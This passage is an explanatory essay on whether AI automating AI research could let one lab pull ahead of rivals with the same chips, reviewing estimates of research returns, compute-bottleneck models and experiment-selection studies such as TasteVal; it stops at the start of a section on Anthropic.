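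Better data counts towards algorithmic efficiency, so a lab that has it can lead a rival with the same chips and architecture. Rivals can't copy a private dataset just by learning how the model works, although they may be able to train on the model's answers or hire the same suppliers. The lead may be uneven, because material written to teach law or programming improves the model most in those subjects. As long as the lead depends on human experts, it probably can't compound as quickly as one built on software alone. Millidge thought covering every skill in this way would be extremely expensive and slow.

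AI could change that if it learned to produce good training material itself. Many past improvements in data came from filtering and selection, which automated researchers could test by training models on different versions of a dataset. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that data shortages would slow an acceleration but not stop it.

### Does finding better methods take large compute?

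A lab with few chips gains little from methods that help only large models, and it may never notice that they work. Byrnes suggests, for example, that the Chinchilla correction did not come until 2022 partly because the error mattered little until training runs became very large, and partly because finding it required many expensive runs. Training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have looked like a waste of time.

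More compute also makes good ideas easier to recognise. A new method has to beat an old one that researchers have spent years tuning, and a modest advantage can be hard to see at small scale. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the transformer before 2026. Even a badly built one might then be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so researchers wouldn't need good judgement to see its promise. If future advances are similar, the lab with the most compute will find and use them first.

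One reply is that labs found methods suited to large scale because compute was growing and they were preparing for the next, larger run. Patel and Han note that much research on model design went into making large runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory limits. With a fixed supply of chips, researchers would have had more reason to look for savings at the scale they already had. The past record is weak evidence about how much they would have found.

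The reply is somewhat persuasive, but labs always had a reason to want methods that save compute at every size, since these would have made their large runs cheaper too. Epoch AI suspects that big gains of this kind are hard to find, because otherwise somebody would probably have found them. But it also observed in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely explanation. Today's larger training runs may also make it possible to develop methods that nobody could have tested a few years ago, and some of these could produce large gains even if compute stopped growing now.

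A forecast for a lab with a fixed stock of chips should probably still start below the historical rate, because part of that rate came from scaling up methods that labs already had. How far below depends largely on data and post-training, and nobody has yet published experiments on either near the scale of the largest models.

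## Are the returns to software research high enough for progress to keep accelerating?

We can't tell whether algorithmic progress will accelerate from its past rate alone. Efficiency may have tripled each year because good ideas were easy to find, or because labs kept hiring more researchers. If hiring was the main reason, progress would slow once the number of researchers stopped growing. We can distinguish these explanations by estimating the returns to software research, r, which measures growth in efficiency relative to growth in research effort.

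### Why the threshold is 1

As long as people do the research, an r above 1 doesn't by itself make progress accelerate, because the pace depends on how quickly the lab can hire. If r is 1.2 and a lab doubles its research effort every year, efficiency rises about 2.3-fold a year.

Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort doubles whenever software efficiency does, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1. But while people still do some essential part of the research, effort doesn't double every time efficiency does, and an r slightly above 1 may not be enough for progress to accelerate.

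How much a lead matters also depends on how far r is above 1. Suppose the first doubling after automation takes a month and AI researchers never duplicate one another's work. If r is 1.2, all the doublings together take about nine months. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) also gives the case of r = 3, in which successive doublings take about 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the whole series takes less than three months. A rival three months behind would start its first doubling only after the leader had reached whatever ceiling ends the process.

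### Dividing one growth rate by another

Nobody has to wait for automated research to estimate r, because human research provides evidence too. In the standard growth equation, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to I^λ / A^β, where I is research effort. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, I^λ and A^β must be rising at the same pace. It follows that

r = λ/β = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research effort

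*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applied this to computer vision, which teaches machines to interpret images. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. The paper measured research effort by the number of people who had published on both computer vision and deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks). That number doubled about every 13 months, so simple division gives an r of 1.45.

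They then used a statistical model that allows for random variation in progress and applied it to several other kinds of software. In a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill added an estimate for language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
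| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | about 0.6 to 1.1 |
| Solvers for logical puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

Chess has by far the best data. Stockfish, a free chess program, has a long record of strength ratings, and its developers log every test of a proposed change. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its efficiency and a daily count of tests. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing grew 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimated return to research of 2.4, almost three times the 0.83 they got by fitting the full model.

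The two figures differ so much because dividing progress by growth in effort works well only when growth is steady. A project whose effort doesn't grow will still make some progress, and dividing that progress by zero would give an infinite r. Slow growth in effort causes a milder version of the same error.

The chess result casts doubt on the other estimates. For each of the other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate, so they combined it with broad assumptions about which values were plausible. Their central estimate for computer vision is very close to the result of simple division. If division overstated r there by as much as it did in chess, the true value would be about 0.5. There is no particular reason to expect an error of the same size, but a single growth rate can't rule it out.

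More data doesn't always make estimates of r more reliable. Erdil and colleagues also examined 66 years of American productivity figures, which suggest an r of only about 0.25. But productivity and the number of researchers had risen so closely together that the figures couldn't reliably show whether researchers had any effect.

Eth and Davidson considered computer vision the most relevant of these fields to frontier AI. They also looked across many families of algorithms, where the typical efficiency gain on large problems was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives an r of 4, though they put little trust in this estimate.

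They then adjusted for progress that training efficiency doesn't measure. Post-training and faster ways to run a model might double r, and new abilities might double it again. This brought their best guess to between 1 and 4, before they allowed for a fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are judgements, and the first relied partly on an informal estimate by Anthropic. Counting the gains from post-training without counting everyone who worked on it could also overstate r.

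Forethought later used lower figures for r, with a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6, according to Tadepalli. Even so, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) gives about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one.

### Weak data and a stretched model

Ho and Whitfill doubt both numbers in the division. A count of papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, transformers rely on residual connections, which let information bypass some of a network's layers and owe a lot to computer vision research. But adding every computer vision paper would include many that had nothing to do with language models. The choice of measure matters even within one field. When Ho and Whitfill count papers, they estimate r for computer vision at 1.26, rather than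 the 1.44 in the table.

They also tried measuring effort inside a lab. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold. Ho and Whitfill estimated that compute accounted for two-thirds of research spending and gave it two-thirds of the weight. In natural-log units, in which growth rates can be averaged, compute grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and efficiency by 1.1. The calculation is

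r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The central estimate of r for language models is nearly 2 when effort is measured by papers and just below 1 when it is measured by a lab's staff and compute. The lab figure may be too low, because OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including academics would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of r.

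But a lab with a fixed stock of chips can increase only the labour part of its effort. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute has two-thirds of the weight, the effective value of r falls to a third of its original value, which puts all their central estimates below 1. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to about 0.6. This is a fairly mild version of the compute shortage, because it assumes that extra labour always helps somewhat.

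The output data are no better, because researchers have an average rate of algorithmic progress rather than a detailed history. They therefore have to assume a steady pace, although reasoning models may have increased it. Some of the fitted values are also implausible. For example, Erdil and colleagues' central estimate of λ for computer vision is 1.4, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of discovery.

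Economists developed the growth equation for whole economies, in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Automated research could multiply effort by thousands. The equation has no limit on how much work can happen in parallel, so it implies that an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress immediately. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. It is also unclear how many additional researchers a smarter AI is worth.

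Ho and Whitfill therefore want experiments more than further analysis of old data. One would vary algorithms and training data separately to find out which causes the gains. Another would randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare what they discover. A third would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones.

Researchers have since run small versions of the first and third. The second would be most informative about a lab with fixed chips, but it is expensive, and labs would have to allocate their scarcest resource at random. Cunningham and colleagues suggest running it with AI researchers in place of people. As a cheaper substitute, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

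### How much research does a better model add?

AI now contributes enough to research that economists can look directly for a feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links: better algorithms raise a model's capability, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more effort leads to better algorithms. If the strengths of the three links multiply to more than 1, each gain in efficiency produces a larger one.

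Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests. In Epoch AI's data on existing models, doubling training compute raises the score by about 4.5 points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, which may not be true if many improvements help mainly at large scale.

They estimate the link from effort to algorithms by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of effort, as in earlier estimates of r. They take efficiency to triple every year and assume that research effort does too, because lab staff had grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips a little more than threefold. That makes the returns exactly 1. The loop then sustains itself if each point of capability adds about 15% to research effort, enough for 4.5 points to double it.

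The remaining link, from capability to research effort, is the hardest to measure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Studies from that time hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Spread over 16 points, that is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required an almost twelvefold gain.

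Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain, and faster engineers don't raise research effort in proportion, because research also depends on experiments. The fraction also combines figures for two different models, since the survey was about Claude Mythos Preview rather than Opus 4.8.

However, 9% is an average over a period in which each new model seems to have helped more than the last, so the recent figure may be higher. In the extreme case where the entire fourfold gain came in the second half of those 16 points, it would be about 17%, which is above the threshold. The relevant figure for the next model is the gain from the latest point, which no lab has published.

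The threshold is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho has guessed, while research effort still triples, the returns rise to about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%. The same survey would then be evidence that the loop is already self-sustaining. But research effort may also be growing faster than assumed, now that labs use far more compute to run AI researchers, which would push the threshold back up. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. That is a reasonable reading of their numbers, but it depends heavily on a rate of progress that nobody has measured well.

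### More AI researchers or more capable ones?

Tadepalli divides research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. All the tasks are necessary to some degree, so a lab can't fully make up for poor choices of experiment by writing more code. Capability determines the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency determines how much work each chip does on them.

Progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to improving efficiency and capability are both above 1, and in the long run the lower return determines the pace. If only efficiency improves quickly, the lab soon has an almost unlimited supply of AI labour for tasks such as programming, but its research has to wait for people to do everything else. If only capability improves, AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the total amount of AI labour doesn't grow.

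Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for r (interval 0.45 to 2.52) covers only efficiency returns. Tadepalli divides the natural log of the yearly gain in efficiency (2.5-fold) by the natural log of the yearly growth in lab staff (2.4-fold). The efficiency gain is a weighted average of four studies. Half the weight goes to a study of how much algorithms have cut the cost of running models at a fixed score on difficult science questions. Two studies of language-model training and one of computer vision share the other half equally.

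The studies disagree so much that the answer depends largely on how much weight each one gets. The returns would be about 1.4 based only on the study of the cost of running AI models, but about 0.1 based only on one of the training studies, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every scale. Running costs are closer to the quantity used in the model, since they determine how many AI researchers a chip can run. But the running-cost study covers only openly available models over about a year and a half.

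The capability returns are higher, at 3.45. To calculate them, Tadepalli started from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Better software accounts for an estimated 46% of this growth. Tadepalli then used METR's records of how long people took to complete 96 tasks to estimate that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. But that figure depends on just 15 tasks of more than four hours, most of them well-defined and automatically scored, whereas real research is messier.

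The last step is to estimate how much the remaining human work holds back the rest. Nobody has measured this for AI research, so Tadepalli borrowed a value from an economic model of AI automation. With that value, each doubling of cumulative research effort raises the limit that human work places on research by a factor of about eleven. In simulations that vary all the inputs, the median capability returns are 2.01, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

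Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the 200,000 simulated draws. A low return on efficiency alone prevented acceleration in 37%, a low return on capability alone in 7%, and low returns on both in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it reflects the chosen ranges as much as the evidence. The result's strong dependence on efficiency is more informative. No draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth.

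Tadepalli describes the model as a theory of AI labour rather than a full account of compute, because it leaves out experiment compute. If growth in research effort includes experiment compute, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the efficiency returns fall to about 0.8.

The model also leaves out two possibilities that could make acceleration more likely. It assumes that AI never takes over the last human tasks, and it doesn't separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any person could. Such an AI might get more from each experiment, which would matter most when experiments are scarce.

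### Why the two 2026 studies lean differently

The studies differ more in the period they describe than in how hard they find ideas are to come by. Cunningham and colleagues put the returns to research at 1, and Tadepalli puts the efficiency returns at 1.07, which is practically the same given the uncertainty. But Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the models of 2025 and 2026 added enough to research to make the loop self-sustaining at that point, while Tadepalli asks where the loop would end up if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have so far.

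Both could therefore be right. AI might add too little to research today but enough later, when it can do most of the tasks. They also estimate a better model's contribution from different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues use researchers' reports of their own productivity, while Tadepalli uses the length of tasks AI can complete. Either estimate could be too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a model that passes a long test may be less useful in a real lab than its score suggests.

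Evidence on whether cheaper AI labour keeps producing gains would help to decide between them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, well before the returns to human work did. This suggests that running more copies of the same model soon yields little further improvement. The experiment covered only one task and one generation of models, but it supports Tadepalli's claim that efficiency can't replace capability.

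The two studies suggest that a leading lab with the same chips as its rivals probably wasn't pulling ahead through a self-sustaining loop by mid-2026. They give much less assurance about the next few years. Returns to software research could become high enough for progress to accelerate at one lab before the others, and outsiders might at first see only somewhat more frequent releases.

### What if only some abilities accelerate?

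AI learns fastest where a computer can check the answer. A computer can test whether a program runs faster or a proof is valid, so an AI can make thousands of attempts and learn from the successful ones. Much of algorithm design can be checked this way. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think a "narrow" acceleration, confined to easily checked tasks, is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

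Acceleration may also stop early if it is narrow. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If the leader makes that process a thousand times more efficient, the total compute needed falls by only about half. A rival that hasn't improved either process needs less than twice as much compute as the leader. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts". They also point out that some processes have little room for improvement. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can at most double in speed.

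A leader in this position might struggle to turn its advantage into revenue, because customers pay for broad usefulness. Without extra revenue, it couldn't buy many more chips than its rivals. Its time lead in the harder parts of research would stay about the same, and rivals could close much of the overall gap by making the same improvements a few months later.

But a lab far ahead only on easily checked tasks could still threaten its rivals' security, because those tasks include breaking into computer systems, where an attack either works or fails. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a narrow system might also discover how to learn from far fewer examples. That would help with the tasks for which checked answers are scarce, so a lead confined to programming and mathematics could spread to other kinds of work.

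## Can more AI researchers make up for a shortage of experiment compute?

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion expect a shortage of experiment compute to stop it. Extra AI researchers could plan experiments better and waste fewer of them, but only up to a point. After that, the supply of experiments would stop growing while each discovery took more of them than the last, so progress would slow.

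Forethought considers this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion, although it doesn't find it convincing in the end.

### A speed limit for research

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. For AI research, it is

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour. All three equal 1 today. The weight α measures how much compute matters at today's mix of compute and labour, and ρ (rho) determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ), so it is below 1 whenever ρ is negative.

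Suppose a lab keeps K at 1 and adds labour without limit. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the compute term, so Y approaches α^(1/ρ). With equal weights on labour and compute, this limit is 2^(1/|ρ|), which is about 5.7 when ρ is −0.4 and 32 when ρ is −0.2. Y has no limit if ρ is zero or positive. At zero, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), which keeps growing as long as labour does.

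| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 times today's | 2 times today's |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 3.9 times | 5.7 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 7.7 times | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1 | 10 times | no limit |

Sceptics have taken values of ρ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI, whom Forethought quotes, used an elasticity of 0.7 from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 study of American manufacturing. That elasticity corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which they argued would stop a software explosion before efficiency had risen tenfold. Other economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts the limit between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

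A tenfold gain in efficiency before progress slows to today's pace is plausible if ideas quickly become harder to find. Suppose algorithms now improve threefold a year, ρ is −0.4 and a lab suddenly gets unlimited AI labour. Its algorithms at first improve at 5.7 times today's pace. If β is 0.5, each doubling of efficiency cuts that pace by 29%, so the lab is back at today's pace after a 32-fold gain, which takes about a year and a half. If β is 0.75, it is back at today's pace after a tenfold gain.

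With β at 0.5, the lab's capability gap over a rival three months behind peaks at about threefold and then shrinks. If ρ is −0.2, the gap peaks at about 29-fold. A compute shortage therefore doesn't stop a leader from pulling ahead for a while, but the size of its lead depends heavily on a number that nobody has measured well.

### How labs divide their budgets

These limits also depend on α, and equal weights are only a convenient assumption. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a lab minimizes its costs, compute's share of research spending equals the percentage gain in research effort from 1% more compute, so budgets are a rough guide to α. If compute has two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, the limit falls from 5.7 to 2.8 times today's pace when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 times when ρ is −0.2.

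The best public breakdown of a frontier lab's compute budget is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024. Press reports put the company's spending at $3 billion on training compute, $1.8 billion on running its models and $1 billion on research compute. The research figure is one year's share of a cost spread over several years of accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it distinguishes training from research, so Epoch AI combined them into a single figure of $5 billion.

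Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs and found that they made up about a tenth of the spending. For GPT-4.5, it assumed that OpenAI used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The spending reports are based on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the last months of the year. OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 was about $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

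The two Chinese companies that Denain and Wu studied have much smaller budgets, $141 million at MiniMax and $216 million at Z.ai. Of the three companies, MiniMax spent the largest share of its budget on final runs, about 23%. Excluding its video models lowers that share to about 12%, close to the other two.

A lab that spends nine times as much on other research compute as on final training runs evidently finds experiments valuable, even if they don't account for all of that money. But its budget shows how much compute matters only at the current mix of compute and researchers, and ρ describes what happens when that mix changes. One way to estimate ρ is to look at how labs have responded as chips became cheaper relative to researchers.

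### What labs did when chips became cheaper

Whitfill and Wu tried to answer this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and chip prices for DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

The price of compute fell steeply relative to wages over the period. A lab that can easily replace researchers with compute should respond by buying so much more compute that its share of the budget rises, whereas the share should fall if the lab needs the two in fixed proportions. Labs bought far more compute, and Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58. On this estimate, labour and compute are strong substitutes, so extra AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

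They then changed one assumption, supposing that a lab needs experiments close in size to its largest models. The relevant input is then research compute divided by training compute. Training runs had grown so fast that these "near-frontier" experiments became more expensive relative to wages. Labs paid for them anyway, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace them. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

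In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, a software explosion requires only that r be above 1, as in the simpler models. If it is below 1, an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next proportional improvement easier to find. They consider that condition implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

There is some reason to prefer the second estimate. Taking training compute into account reversed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if experiments didn't have to grow with the largest models. The first estimate is also less stable, since calculating chip prices differently lowered it to 0.89, just below 1. With equal weights, a value of 0.89 would still allow research to go about 300 times faster than today, so falling below 1 wouldn't matter much at first.

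The data are too weak to support either estimate strongly. Few labs publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that most of what OpenAI calls training compute doesn't go into final runs. One critic calculated that, under the one-third assumption, OpenAI's research compute for 2023 and 2024 would have cost about $30 million, but the company spent at least $1 billion on it in 2024 alone.

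An error of the same proportion every year wouldn't affect the estimates, but one whose proportion varied from year to year would. The second estimate is especially sensitive to a varying error, because holding the ratio of research to training compute constant also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant.

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, now describe these findings as inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, also call the evidence on compute mixed. They think a software explosion probably can't happen if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but they think nobody yet knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

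### Could the limit be much higher than in manufacturing?

Forethought thinks that estimates from manufacturing overstate how much a shortage of compute would limit AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas automated research could change that ratio by many orders of magnitude. Estimates of ρ over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. AI researchers might reorganise a lab in days or weeks.

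The manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of extra workers, but not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a lab were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times, which is more than unlimited labour could achieve if ρ were −0.4. Forethought finds it implausible that unlimited labour would speed progress up less than tenfold, and doubts that the limit is below 30-fold, so it thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. A sceptic could reply that the limit really is low.

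Forethought also argues that near-frontier experiments can't have been the main constraint on algorithmic progress. In the ten years before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so fewer such experiments were possible, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of these experiments strictly limits progress, though some of the progress came from applying existing methods at larger scale rather than from new experiments.

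Readers of Forethought's essay raised a more basic objection, that the formula assumes today's labs have a balanced mix of labour and compute. It gives the wrong answer for an unbalanced lab, such as one with today's chips but only one researcher, who thinks ten times more slowly than an ordinary employee. With ρ at −0.4, the formula would imply that even unlimited superhuman labour couldn't make this lab more than about six times faster, yet real labs are already faster than it by much more than that. The essay's author replied that today's mix does seem roughly balanced, because labs pay very high salaries for the best researchers, and those researchers still ask for more chips.

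The history of AI is harder to reconcile with a low ρ. One reader estimated that experiment compute had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If ρ were well below zero, adding more of one of these inputs should by now help very little, and labs should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips. Neither has happened. The author accepted this argument and became more confident that ρ is above −0.2. The argument is weaker, though, if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less.

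Readers pointed out to Whitfill and Wu that more efficient software increases the number of experiments as well as the number of AI researchers. If both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the elasticity is, and the condition for acceleration is again r above 1. Whitfill and Wu accepted this for the compute-based version of their model, but it doesn't hold in the near-frontier version, where experiments get larger as the largest models do.

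A lab could get around a shortage of experiment compute for a while by building models of the same capability with less and less compute, instead of training more capable ones. It would end up with a very large workforce of AI researchers, but it is still an open question whether that workforce could then produce a more capable model without large experiments.

Forethought gave a 10–40% chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks. It defined an explosion as a rise of at least 100,000-fold in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. At a historical rate of threefold a year, software progress would take more than ten years to produce that rise. Because the threshold is so high, a leading lab could open up a large temporary gap without ever reaching it.

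### Getting more from the same chips

Labour can replace compute only if researchers find ways to learn more from each hour of chip time. The simplest way is to waste less of it. Denain and Wu note that chips sit idle between research runs, and that failed jobs and debugging waste more time. AI researchers that write fewer bugs and start the next run as soon as one finishes could recover some of this time, but the gain is limited. If half the chip time is wasted, eliminating all the waste only doubles the number of useful experiments.

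Experimenting on smaller models could save much more compute. If a lab can learn as much from a model a thousandth the size of its largest one, it can run a thousand times as many experiments. Forethought points out that a washing-machine factory has no clear equivalent to these small-scale experiments. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed saving, however large, doesn't change whether progress accelerates indefinitely. To change that, the test models would have to keep shrinking relative to frontier models as the frontier models grow.

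Researchers can also save compute by skipping experiments whose results they can predict. If they decide in advance what failure would look like, they can stop a bad run after an hour instead of a day. Better algorithms then reduce the compute that the remaining experiments need. Until recently, nobody had directly measured how well AI decides which experiments to run and when to stop them.

### AI as a chooser of experiments

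In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this on eight research tasks, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist hostile prompts. They kept the details secret so that no model could have learned the answers. In each attempt, the model under test described experiments in words. A second AI agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran the experiments on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reported the results. This separated the ability to choose experiments from the ability to program them. An attempt ended after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours overall.

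They also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to direct the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the baseline. If the expert who made that attempt needed 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient with experiment compute.

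Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, at 2.3 times the efficiency of the best expert attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since then (interval 1.7 to 5 months). Jaffe and Sherburn trust this trend more than any single model's score.

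The leading models' final scores, relative to the experts', have improved much more slowly, doubling about every 14.6 months over the whole period with no sign of acceleration. AI has rapidly become quicker at reaching results that an expert could reach, but its ability to surpass those results has grown more slowly.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the research literature in the 540 final submissions they classified, or in about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. The experts invented nothing either. Most of their submissions, like most of the better AI ones, combined known methods. Forty hours on one chip may not be enough for invention, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI could discover something as important as the transformer.

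In one part of the study, Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 spend more time reasoning between experiments. It then often predicted results, set conditions for abandoning a run and read more of the literature. It used compute 38% more efficiently but cost 53% more money. The uncertainty interval for the efficiency gain includes zero, but efficiency also rose as they raised the reasoning setting from lowest to highest, so more thinking probably does save some experiments.

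AI still has weaknesses as an experimenter. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run to check its results. When Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, the best model closed about half the gap between a naive guess's error and the smallest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models will close 90% of that gap by about October 2030.

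Real research is also messier than these tasks, which had quick and reliable scoring. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of them, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the experts weren't tested on the harder version.

The models also did not have to decide which problems were worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to this by asking models to choose between two AI safety research proposals at a time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Choosing at random would give 50%.

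### Does better judgement remove the bottleneck?

TasteVal weakens the objection because it suggests the useful supply of experiments can grow without more chips. In the production function, getting 2.3 times as much from each experiment has the same effect as having 2.3 times the compute, so the speed limit rises by that factor. With ρ at −0.4 and equal weights, the limit rises from 5.7 to 13 times today's pace. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would grow faster than the world's stock of AI chips, which doubles about every seven months according to figures Cunningham and colleagues cite.

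Jaffe and Sherburn also measured the trend against the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since December 2025, efficiency has doubled with every 4.6 points, a gain of about 15% per point. This is almost exactly the threshold at which Cunningham and colleagues found that the software loop would sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues based their own estimate of 9% on engineers' reported productivity and didn't separately measure better choice of experiments. If the gains from productivity and from better choice of experiments don't overlap, adding them could put the loop above the threshold.

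But Jaffe and Sherburn's calculation assumes that AI directs every experiment and that labs spend nothing on human researchers. If people still account for a third of research spending, the case becomes much weaker, and it fails once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. The 15% is also uncertain, with an interval of about 8% to 22%.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put the trend into the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from Kokotajlo and colleagues. Better research judgement alone then made progress faster and faster in 88% of simulations, up from 51%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that a trend less than a year old will continue, and that it holds for data centres as well as single chips.

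That second assumption is the doubtful one, because it is what the sceptics dispute. Every experiment in TasteVal was small, and success meant doing well at that same size. A model could excel at this and still be unable to tell which ideas will work in a training run a million times larger. If AI researchers can't judge this from small tests, they will still need large experiments, though they will choose them more wisely, and a lab will have enough compute for only a few.

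Better judgement can put one lab ahead of another with the same chips, so the race is less even than the simplest version of the bottleneck argument suggests. A lab whose AI learns twice as much from each experiment can learn as fast as if its chips ran twice as fast. On the recent trend, a three-month lead in AI models would give a lab about that much advantage, but a rival with enough extra chips could cancel it out.

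## How much has AI sped up AI research so far, and has any lab pulled away?

Jaffe and Sherburn tested AI researchers on one chip at a time. The best evidence on a whole lab is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the increase was due to AI. Anthropic and OpenAI have also published data on how their own researchers use AI. But a lab that speeds up doesn't necessarily pull away, because its rivals may be speeding up too.

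### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

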